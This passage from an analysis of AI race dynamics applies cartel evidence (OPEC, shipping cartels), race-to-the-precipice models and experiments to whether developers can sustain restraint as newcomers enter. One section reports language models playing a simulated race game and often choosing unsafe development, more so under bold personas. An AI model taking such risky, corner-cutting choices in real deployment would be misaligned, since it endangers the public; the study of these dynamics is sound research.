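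Gradual accommodation appeals only to patient newcomers. Suppose a newcomer gets nothing for two periods and then a third of the total profit forever. At δ = 0.9, the present value of this is 2.7 times one period's total profit, well above the one period's profit it could take by undercutting everyone at once. At δ = 0.5, it is worth about a sixth of one period's profit, so the newcomer undercuts. Deterrence fails, as it did with the conditional newcomer, if the price war starts only after the newcomer has made its money. That delay could be long among AI developers, which may need months to answer a rival's new model, whereas a shop can answer a price cut the same afternoon.

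Entry could even help incumbents to hold back. Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* studies firms that can go bankrupt in a price war and never return. Under some conditions, including no entry, patient firms start a price war at once and fight until at most one is left. Wiseman finds that the possibility of entry may make collusion easier. One plausible reason is that a monopoly is worth less if newcomers can enter the market. The same may be true of AI. A state that thinks it can win the race permanently has a strong motive to push ahead, and that motive should weaken if it expects new rivals to keep appearing. This effect works against the condition on q, and neither theory nor the 2026 debate settles which is stronger.

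### How long cartels last and what ends them

The best available evidence on the balance between these effects comes from cartels, groups of firms that fix prices or divide markets by explicit agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews many studies of them. Members of these cartels talked to each other and kept records, and some of the cartels were legal, advantages that developers under tacit restraint lack. Most of the cartels still had no court to enforce their agreements, and had to solve the same incentive problem as the developers.

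In nine large samples of cartels, the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The 10-year average comes from Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported. Many cartels collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and a few last for decades. Four of the samples, two by Paul Eckbo and one each by Griffin and Suslow, also record why international cartels ended. Levenstein and Suslow added 19 industries with detailed case studies, covering 50 separate episodes of collusion.

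| Sample | Cartels or episodes | Average duration (years) | Ended by entry or substitute products | Ended by cheating or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 3.8 | 26% | 43% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 4.6 | 41% | 59% |
| Griffin | 54 | 7.3 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 3.7 | 15% | 24% |
| Case studies | 50 | 14 (median 6) | just over a third | about a third |

The figure of 3.7 years for Suslow's sample covers only the 28 cartels that the Second World War did not cut short. The average for all 71 is 8.3 years. Griffin counted more than one cause for some cartels. The case-study figure for entry excludes substitute products.

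In the case studies, entry was the most common cause of breakdown, while secret cheating ended fewer than one episode in ten. Most disagreements among members were open disputes over how to share the profits. Internal conflict mattered more in the larger samples. Part of the difference probably comes from how breakdowns were classified, since a dispute over quotas may begin when a newcomer has taken some of the market. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that entry and adjusting the agreement to changing conditions are the biggest challenges cartels face, ahead of cheating.

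These figures give a rough estimate of q, the yearly chance that a newcomer ends the cartel. If a typical cartel lasts five years, its chance of ending in any given year is about 0.2. If entry causes a third of these endings, q is about 0.07. That is well below the 0.44 that restraint can withstand at δ = 0.9, and below the limit of 0.17 at δ = 0.6. On these numbers, the prospect of entry would seldom have been enough to stop firms from colluding.

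The estimate is probably too low for industries in general, because firms form cartels mostly where entry is difficult. Andrew Dick found that American export cartels tended to arise in industries with slow entry. Where entry was easy, cartels did poorly. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the 19th century, with help from some state governments, but no arrangement lasted more than a year or two. Levenstein and Suslow report a similar failure among distillers in the late 19th century. The samples also depend on which cartels prosecutors caught or historians found interesting, and nobody knows how the undetected ones differ.

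Some evidence suggests that the danger grows with time, as in the variation with a rising q. Levenstein and Suslow observe that bargaining problems sometimes ease as members learn to work together, but entry becomes more likely because outsiders have had longer to respond to the high price. One study they review found that a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Growth in demand also has two opposing effects. If profits grow at a rate g, future profits matter more, and the condition for two firms without entry becomes δ(1 + g) ≥ 1/2. But growth also attracts newcomers. A British study by George Symeonidis found collusion most likely in markets with moderate growth and less likely in those that were shrinking or growing very fast, as the AI market is.

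Fiona Scott Morton's *Entry and Predation* (1996) examines how British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929 chose between fighting an entrant and admitting it. They fought entrants that had less money, experience or size, or that arrived when trade was poor, and formally admitted some of the others without conflict. A typical price war lasted three months and halved prices on the routes the entrant served. Scott Morton and Joel Podolny later found that the cartels were also more likely to accommodate owners of high social status.

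Newcomers with little money are the easiest to drive out. This is some comfort for AI restraint, because a weak startup cannot hold out against established rivals for long. But the shipping cartels drove entrants out by cutting prices on a few routes for a few months, and the equivalent among AI developers would be to speed up development, which restraint is supposed to avoid. Other cartels relied on the state. Salt producers obtained regulations, potash producers an export tariff, and citric acid producers protection against cheap imports. Sceptics of the 2026 pacing proposals suspect the leading AI labs of wanting something similar.

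*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) follows modern international cartels and distinguishes those ended by antitrust action from those that ended naturally, including through defection, dissension or entry. Cartels became significantly more likely to end, from any cause, after 1995, when the authorities stepped up enforcement. Individual firms' discount rates also mattered, which fits the theory. A cartel may be in danger when one member runs short of money, even if nothing has changed in the market.

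### OPEC and American shale

The oil market is a clear modern case of restraint threatened by newcomers that nobody could punish individually. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, raises the price of oil when its members hold back production. Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their review because governments pursue stability and political influence as well as profit. This makes OPEC a poor test of cartel theory but a useful comparison for AI, where states are among the players.

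As American companies learned to extract oil from shale on a large scale, US crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to almost 9 million in 2014. Hundreds of companies took part, many of them small and heavily in debt. A shale well yields most of its oil in the first few years, and a company can drill a new one within months. Shale producers are therefore in effect short-run players, responding mainly to the current price and the price they can lock in for the next year or two. None is large enough to affect the price alone, so none has a reason to hold back for fear of what OPEC might do later.

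The price of oil fell from about 115 dollars a barrel in June 2014 to below 80 in November. OPEC met in Vienna on 27 November and decided not to cut production. Ali al-Naimi, the Saudi oil minister, explained afterwards that if his country cut, the price would rise and producers in Russia, Brazil and the American shale fields would take its share of the market. This is the argument about x and y in the game with a newcomer that always pushes. Saudi Arabia expected to lose more to the newcomers if it cut production than if it didn't, so restraint was no longer worthwhile.

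The oil price fell below 30 dollars a barrel in January 2016. Many shale companies went bankrupt, but US production dropped by only about a tenth, from about 9.6 million barrels a day in the spring of 2015 to about 8.5 million in the autumn of 2016, a small fall compared with the fall in price. The surviving companies had cut their costs, and bankrupt ones often passed their wells to new owners. OPEC had punished the newcomers severely, but this did not deter them from drilling again as soon as the price recovered.

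At the end of 2016 OPEC changed course and agreed to cut production by about 1.2 million barrels a day. Eleven other countries, led by Russia, promised to cut about 0.6 million more, and the enlarged group became known as OPEC+. Russia was an established producer but new to the restraint. It was worth admitting because it was large enough to affect the price and would still be selling oil in twenty years. The group could not admit the shale companies on similar terms, because there were too many of them and American antitrust law forbids them to agree on production.

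The enlarged group, OPEC+, raised the price of oil, and shale producers responded by pumping more. By early 2020 the United States was producing close to 13 million barrels a day, more than 4 million above its 2016 low. That increase was over twice the cut OPEC+ had originally agreed, although some of it would have happened anyway as drilling became cheaper.

The restraint broke down on 6 March 2020. Demand was collapsing because of the coronavirus, and OPEC proposed cutting another 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused. Russian oil executives had complained for some time that the cuts merely made room for American shale. Saudi Arabia responded within days by offering large discounts and promising to raise its production above 12 million barrels a day, and the price fell by about a quarter on 9 March. The new shale producers had weakened the restraint by reducing what each member gained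 from it, but the price war began only after the fall in demand led one member to abandon it.

The price war lasted about five weeks, until the members of OPEC+ agreed on 12 April to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest cut in the group's history. US production fell by roughly 3 million barrels a day that spring without any agreement, because many wells lost money at the prevailing price. Because of the pandemic, it is impossible to say how much of this drop the price war caused by itself. US production later recovered and passed its previous record in 2023.

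OPEC's experience supports two of the theoretical results. Long-run players maintained restraint for years beside newcomers that ignored every threat, though their share of the market shrank steadily. Admitting a large, patient outsider also secured its cooperation, but not permanently. OPEC's experience gives less support to the idea that a harsh enough response will deter entry.

### How AI developers differ from cartels

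All of these comparisons understate how hard it is for AI developers to monitor each other's restraint. Members of successful cartels put a great deal of effort into watching each other. In seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, cartel members sold through a joint agency, which made secret price cuts almost impossible. Members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s exchanged monthly sales figures. Oil shipments are easier to monitor because tankers are visible from space. AI developers' sales show little about whether they are exercising restraint, because restraint concerns what they train.

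Newcomers make it harder for firms to monitor each other. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which a firm sees only its own sales, and demand disappears at random with probability µ. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has disappeared or a rival has cheated, so it has to start a price war in either case. Even the longest price wars sustain collusion only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(2(1 − µ)), which is impossible once µ exceeds 1/2. Newcomers that take customers from an AI developer would have the same effect as these random losses of demand.

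Restraint is also harder to sustain when the decisions that matter are rare and large. The US government used to buy vaccines in bulk partly to undermine collusion among suppliers, because a few big contracts made undercutting more tempting and delayed any retaliation. Large training runs are similar, since a developer starts only a few of them and each may decide who leads.

The biggest difference between cartels and AI developers is that a developer cannot give back a gain in capability. In the citric acid cartel, a producer that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid at the end of the year from a member that had sold less. That undid the gain, and the cartel continued. A developer that has trained a more capable model than it was supposed to can choose not to release it, but it will still have the model, and its engineers will still know how they built it.

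The running game understates this, because the deviator gains only once. As a further extension, suppose that A keeps a lead worth b in every period of the race that follows its push, until a newcomer arrives and wipes it out. The condition becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ 2/(4 − b)

With b = 1, the right-hand side is 2/3 instead of 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the highest chance of entry at which restraint holds drops from 0.44 to about 0.26, and at δ = 0.6 restraint fails even without a newcomer. With b = 2, restraint fails however patient the developers are. The condition is stricter still if the lead lasts beyond the newcomer's arrival.

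Innovation by the incumbents also weakens restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues find that the chance ρ of a breakthrough that lets one firm drive out the other has the same effect as an outside innovator, and they conclude that collusion is less of a concern in innovative markets. The two chances compound, so at δ = 0.9 restraint survives if q and ρ are each 0.2, but not if each is 0.3. Restraint in AI could lower ρ, since a slower pace should mean fewer breakthroughs, but the widening gap raises q. Price-fixing firms have no comparable way to reduce the danger from each other's research.

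A failed entrant's effects are also more likely to last in AI than in other industries. A survey by Paul Geroski, cited by Levenstein and Suslow, found that more than 60 percent of the firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982 were gone within five years. When a shipping line or a shale driller fails, its customers return to the survivors, or the price recovers. An AI startup can fail after publishing a model or a method that others go on using. The result that restraint can tolerate twice the chance of entry when entrants stay for only one period requires the market to return to its previous state when they leave. A short-lived AI newcomer may therefore have to count as a permanent one.

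## Whether extra and trailing competitors take more risk

A newcomer adds a competitor to the race and usually starts behind the leaders. The extra competitor lowers everyone's chance of winning, which may make all of them less careful. Starting behind may also give the newcomer its own reason to take risks. The models and experiments below mostly deal with one of these effects at a time. In them, developers choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster, so this choice is close to the one between restraint and pushing ahead.

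### How the number of teams changes the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how the number of competitors affects risk-taking. In it, n teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so when µ is large, capability matters much more than reducing precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

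Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the added risk of disaster matters only if the team wins. Gain and cost balance when

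s = µ/(e·n)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e·n). If µ is at least e·n, every team takes full precautions.

An extra team leaves the benefit of cutting corners unchanged but makes each team less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions matter. Similarly, each newcomer to a price-fixing group leaves the other firms a smaller share to protect. With µ = 2 and e = 1, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in three. Only the product of e and n matters here, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1.

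The formulas by Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1, depending on what the teams know:

| Teams know the capability of | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| themselves only | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| everyone | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowing more about how good rivals' models are makes the race more dangerous. This is a problem for tacit restraint, which depends on developers being able to watch each other. A developer could in principle learn how fast a rival is going without learning how good its models are, but an evaluator inside a lab would probably learn both.

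Extra teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ = 10 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. But at e = 1, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 7.3, where the chance of disaster is already down to 2.5%. The effect matters more when teams hardly mind losing to each other. At e = 0.1, five teams become safer than two when the chance of disaster is still about 26%.

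In all these cases the extra team is as likely as any other to be the strongest, which is not true of most newcomers. The case in which everyone's capability is known can be extended to a newcomer that starts behind, although Armstrong and colleagues do not do this. The strongest team always wins in this case, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by taking enough risk to overtake it. Suppose e = 1, the leader's capability is 1.6 and the runner-up's is 1.2. The leader then chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A newcomer that stays well behind, at 0.9, changes nothing, but one that quickly reaches 1.5 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

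### One unsafe team among many

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race that takes many rounds. Safe teams move at speed 1 and pay a cost in every round. Unsafe teams move at a higher speed v and pay nothing, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. In every round the teams share a benefit in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish also takes a large prize, which tied teams split. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out what a rational team would do. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditionally safe players start safe but switch to unsafe after any round in which someone else was unsafe.

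If the final prize is much larger than the gains from each round, the teams are better off when all are safe, provided that p > 1 − 1/v. This condition does not depend on the number of teams. But safe play is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the reverse only if

p > 1 − 1/(n·H_n·v)

where H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The reason is that a safe team gets part of the prize only if every team in its group is safe. An unsafe team gets part of it whatever the others do, and shares it only with other unsafe teams. Adding up the prize shares over all possible mixes of rivals produces the factor n·H_n.

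At v = 1.5, teams play safe only if the risk of a setback is at least 0.78 with two teams, 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. They would all be better off if everyone played safe at any risk above 0.33. Each newcomer therefore widens the range of risks at which teams race against their common interest, and a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

Conditionally safe teams do no better in a race for a large prize. A rival that plays one unsafe round gets ahead, and it stays ahead if both teams then go at the same speed. A team cannot win back the prize by retaliating, so the threat of retaliation does not deter rivals.

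In very long races, the gains from each round matter more than the prize, and Han and colleagues find that conditional restraint survives more easily. If nobody detects unsafe work, conditional restraint has the advantage over always being unsafe whenever the setback risk p exceeds c/b, the cost of safety divided by the total benefit per round, regardless of the number of teams. But this result depends on a generous assumption that conditionally safe teams face no setback risk from the unsafe rounds they play in retaliation. If they bore the same risk as other unsafe teams, the threshold would be n·c/b, where n is the number of teams. With b = 6 and c = 1, that is 0.33 for two teams and 0.83 for five, compared with 0.17 in the original.

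The model also measures welfare only by what the teams earn, so its conclusion that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking doesn't account for the effects on people outside the race.

### What players do when they fall behind

Models of this kind make assumptions about how competitors respond to incentives, but there was little direct evidence of how people behave in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a two-company version of such a race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They list *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, among recent models of how competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

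Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel, 340 completed the study. Each played a company racing one other company. Each round, both companies chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The two companies shared a benefit of 4 points per round in proportion to their speeds, and a safe company paid 1 point. Two safe companies earned 1 point each, and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

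The winner, or both companies if they tied, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. The loser kept its earnings and had no risk of a setback.

Unlike in the running example, racing together earned players more points per round than restraining together, so only the risk of a setback made restraint worthwhile. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68, reduced by the chance of a setback. Mutual restraint was therefore better whenever the maximum risk was above about 13%.

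The size of the risk made little difference. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The preregistered comparison between 60% and 90% showed practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% treatment, which was added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, did not predict their development choices either.

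Fernández Domingos and Han based the title's claim about falling behind on an analysis they ran after these null results. They estimated how the odds of an unsafe choice depended on the previous round and on the gap between the companies. Seeing the rival choose unsafe development had the clearest effect. If a company had itself chosen safe development in the previous round and the gap was average, this multiplied its odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

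Being behind had a smaller and less certain effect. If both companies had just been safe, each step of lag raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. One unsafe round puts a company only half a step ahead of a safe rival, and a lag of that size would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 54%. The estimate is barely significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and is not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The effect reversed after a player's own unsafe round, when those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. In the preregistered model, the effects of the rival's last choice and of the gap both just miss significance.

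The estimate may still understate the true effect because nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind. Players got ahead by being unsafe, so the leaders include many people who prefer unsafe development anyway, which hides some of the recklessness caused by falling behind. Consistent with this explanation, the estimate grows when the analysis accounts for players' first choices.

A player who had fallen so far behind that they were sure to lose also faced no setback from unsafe development, and earned 1.4 points more per round by choosing it, whatever the rival did. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who was sure to win would lose about 7 points on average from each extra unsafe round. Players who fell behind may therefore have been chasing the prize, or taking the extra points because doing so no longer carried any risk. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives.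 The same ambiguity applies to newcomers to the AI race, since a startup that expects to fail and has no hope of catching up might still take risks because it has little of its own to lose from an accident.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human players in the same game. Seven models played the two-company version. In the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

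Players with similar averages could behave very differently. When Pham and colleagues grouped the players' first five rounds by similarity, they found eleven common patterns. Humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Almost all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's games fell into two patterns, each of which began with both companies safe.

The reanalysis of the human data also bears on the effect of falling behind. It used a statistical model to predict each choice from five facts about the race. Among humans, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the companies for 14%, so human players seem to have reacted mainly to what their rival had just done. For GPT-5-nano, the gap had the greatest weight, at 44%, but GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices so rarely that the predictions were no better than chance at identifying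 them.

Two of the models also played in races of three, four and five companies, a total of 180 races:

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing this to the number of companies alone, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed too. The companies shared 4 points per round regardless of their number, so if all of them were safe, each earned 0.33 points with three companies, broke even with four, and lost 0.2 points with five. A newcomer that brought no new customers would similarly reduce what each real developer earns, but the comparison cannot separate this effect from that of having one more rival.

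Position mattered for one of the two models, GPT-5-nano. It chose unsafe development in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was in last place, which is the direction the human study suggested. The order reversed when the instructions described the company's head as willing to take big risks. Leaders then chose unsafe development 63% of the time and trailing companies 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because the companies that were most often unsafe had become the leaders. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85% of the time in every position unless its instructions gave it a personality.

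Changing the attitude to risk described in a model's instructions from the most cautious to the boldest raised its unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, a far larger effect than that of the race itself. Among humans, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to play. Language models may also not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how the race had changed after a round only 22% of the time. They did not test the other models this way. For now, language models are better suited to trying out an experiment's design than to predicting how human competitors will behave.

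### A test of entry

These games can show whether people facing known incentives respond in the direction a theory predicts. The human results give some support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the next, since the strongest pattern was that players followed their rival into unsafe development. They are much weaker evidence of how large the response would be at a real AI developer. The main prize was worth £2, and a player's total bonus could not exceed £5. One person played each company and had two minutes to make a decision, whereas real developers have boards, investors and safety staff, and can talk to each other and to governments. A setback cost players only their own earnings, but an AI accident could harm the public and every other developer.

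The most important omission for newcomers is that no company joined after the first round. All companies started at the same point, so one could fall behind only through its own and its rivals' choices. An experiment with entry would also remove this problem, because the experimenter could randomly assign when the newcomer arrives and how far behind it starts.

The following design would separate the effect of numbers from that of position. All races would last at least ten rounds, and the newcomer would arrive after the fifth:

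| Group | Rounds 1–5 | From round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 2 companies | 2 companies |
| Level entry | 2 companies | a third joins, level with the leader |
| Trailing entry | 2 companies | a third joins, one step behind the last company |
| Three throughout | 3 companies | 3 companies |

Comparing level entry with no entry would show how an extra rival affects the two incumbents. Comparing trailing entry with level entry would show how the newcomer's lag affects its own choices and the incumbents'. The group with three companies throughout would show whether a rival that arrives late is more disruptive than one present from the start. With three companies, the benefit per round should rise from 4 to 6 points so that each company still gets 1 point from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual racing.

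Some newcomers should leave after three rounds and keep their earnings, while others should stay to the end. Comparing the two groups would directly test whether players without a future damage restraint more than players with one. The experimenters could also tell some pairs at the start that a newcomer might arrive, to see whether the incumbents begin pushing before it does. Each unsafe round should add to the chance of a disaster that wipes out everyone's earnings, including the loser's. Trailing players could then no longer earn money without risk, as they could in the original game, and the risk would be closer to the one that developers fear from advanced AI.

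The main difficulty is sample size. Each of the four groups would need roughly 140 races to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, the largest difference between treatments in the human experiment. That is about 1,500 participants, more than four times as many as completed the original study, and each variation would need more. At the original rates of pay, 1,500 participants would cost at most about £11,000.

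## Startups and how far ahead they look

A startup's horizon depends on its money, its owners and whether they plan to sell it, whereas in an experiment the designer decides how long a newcomer stays. Few startups care only about the present, as the short-run player in game theory does, but a startup can still undo restraint if its discount factor δ is below the level that restraint requires.

### What shortens a startup's horizon and what lengthens it

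Most AI startups spend more than they earn, so their cash will last only a limited number of months, known as their runway. Before it runs out, the founders have to persuade investors to fund another round, and their best argument is a model that beats their rivals' models. Restraint puts them at a disadvantage before the round, and they benefit from it only afterwards, if the company survives.

Many startups also end in a sale. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that upstarts shut out by powerful incumbents can only sell to one of them or close. Inflection, a chatbot developer, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Founders who expect an outcome like this want to impress a buyer soon.

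A young company also has little reputation to lose. Google's Jeff Dean told staff in December 2022 that Google moved more conservatively than a small startup because it faced more "reputational risk", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Who runs the company may matter too. Thomas Rietz of the University of Iowa reports in Business Record's *University Research* that firms cut corners more when their owners also managed them, both in theory and in experiments. Founders run most AI startups and often control them.

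Owning shares can make a founder look further ahead. A share's price reflects the profits investors expect in all later years, so a founder who holds shares loses money today if investors think a race will ruin those profits, even if the founder plans to leave. A stock market listing strengthens the effect by putting a public price on the company. But this works only if investors believe restraint is profitable. If they reward speed, a founder with a large stake has a strong reason to race. A founder who has already sold shares privately has less at risk either way.

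Startups also depend on longer-lived companies. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power, had both invested in Anthropic by 2024. A supplier that will be in business in twenty years may object to conduct that a startup would risk, and so may a regulator whose approval the startup will need again. Anthropic also built a long-term outlook into its structure. Its board may weigh a public mission against returns to investors, and a trust whose members own no shares was to choose three of the five directors by the end of 2024. Perrigo remarks that this still leaves power with a small, unaccountable group.

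### From survival to a discount factor

The risk that a startup will close or be sold lowers its effective δ, just as the chance that someone wins the race for good did for A. Suppose the founders value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, the company has a 70% chance each year of staying independent, and the founders gain nothing more from restraint once it closes or is sold. Their effective δ is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is above the 1/2 that restraint needs in the running game, so the startup restrains. It would stop if its yearly chance of staying independent fell below about 56%.

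The five-year survival rate in Geroski's survey of American industries implies that a new firm survives each year with a probability of about 0.83, which gives an effective δ of 0.75. By this measure, an ordinary startup is less patient than an incumbent but much more patient than a short-run player.

The calculation leaves out the funding round by assuming that the startup is equally likely to survive whether it restrains or pushes. Suppose instead that restraint gives it a 70% chance of surviving each year, and that pushing raises this to 85% because it produces the striking model that investors want. The payoff is 0 once the company fails. Restraining for as long as it survives is worth 3/(1 − 0.63), or about 8.1. Pushing is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year that the company survives, or about 8.3. The startup therefore pushes, even though its founders are as patient as before. A well-funded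 incumbent, whose survival does not depend on its next model, would not have this reason to push.

A startup may break the restraint out of concern for its future. Money would remedy this, because a startup with several years of cash no longer has to choose between restraint and survival.

### How a company can outlast its people

Large companies change their leaders every few years too, but this need not make them short-sighted. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that if an organisation lasts indefinitely and its members' stays overlap, members with finite careers will cooperate more than a static model predicts. It can even be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. yyasuda (2005), an economics blog, quotes David Pearce's explanation that a young person who defects would lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of their life.

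The running game can illustrate the mechanism with an example that does not come from the published models. Developers A and B each appoint a chief executive for six years, and their appointments are three years apart. Executives care only about payoffs during their own terms, so nothing can deter them from pushing in their last year. Both companies restrain in every year except the last of either executive's term, when the departing executive pushes alone and the other company tolerates it. Over six years, an executive therefore gets 3, 3, 0, 3, 3 and 5. If anyone pushes out of turn, both companies race from then on, whoever leads them.

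At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, no executive gains by pushing early. The arrangement holds for any δ above about 0.71, while executives who never leave need only a δ above 1/2. An executive in mid-term accepts a payoff of 0 because a payoff of 5 comes at the end of the term. Longer terms make the exceptional years rarer.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that players with finite lives can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the overlaps between them are long enough. His proof does not need Fudenberg and Maskin's extra condition about rewarding those who punish. In his construction, as Pearce describes it, the punishers collect their reward after the defector has died.

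*Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2023) shows that players whose careers start and end at different times can reach payoffs that no mixture of the one-round outcomes provides, because a player near the start of a career and one near the end value the same future year differently. The gain is largest when players receive more early in their careers. But good conduct in the example above depends on a reward at the end of the term, so a company may have to give up part of the possible gain to keep its leaders behaving well.

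All of this requires the organisation to last and its newer staff to overlap with those they replace, and a startup may meet neither condition. When another company hires the founders and most of the staff in one week, as Microsoft did with Inflection, hardly anyone is left to carry on an understanding with rivals.

A company can also take a long view because its owners can sell it. In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, first published in English in 1990, Kreps (2011) considers people who are in business only briefly but trade under a name they can buy and sell. Customers trust the name until an owner abuses their trust, which makes the name worthless to the next buyer. Itoh (2016) points out in *A Retrospective* that in this theory the firm, not any individual, bears the reputation.

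The same reasoning carries over to restraint. Suppose that a startup which has kept the restraint sells for p more than one which has broken it. An owner who stays for a single year restrains if

3 + δp ≥ 5

The next owner pays p for an extra 2 this year and the chance to resell, so p = 2 + δp, or p = 2/(1 − δ). Putting this into the first condition gives δ ≥ 1/2. This is the same threshold as for an owner who stays forever, so in this simple case a market for companies fully makes up for the owners' short stays.

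The prospect of selling a firm's name does less to encourage good conduct when buyers know less. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied a market in which customers cannot see a firm change hands, and found no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. A clean record is then weak evidence of how the next owner will behave. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. But Filipovich (2000) found that in economies with a finite number of generations, trade in names does not improve conduct and can make it worse. This matters for AI if the race between developers has an end point.

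An AI startup that hopes to be acquired gains little from a record of restraint. The likely buyers are incumbents, which already take part in the restraint and so have no reason to pay for a startup's place in it. They pay for engineers and models, so the startup may gain a good deal from a model that shows what its engineers can do.

### Google's chatbot and OpenAI's

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT but kept it from the public. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started the project, which Google described in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer,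 who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA.

Google showed prerecorded conversations with LaMDA in May 2021 and considered releasing a version a year later. According to Blake Lemoine, who was an engineer there, Google dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused a controversy inside the company. Current and former employees said executives also feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, the source of most of its parent company's revenue.

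OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman introduced it as "an early demo", and Brockman later said that no one on the staff had liked it that much, as Willison (2025) recalls. Pichai declared a "code red" in December, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and gave the public limited access in March. An internal Google presentation described a fast track for product reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept.

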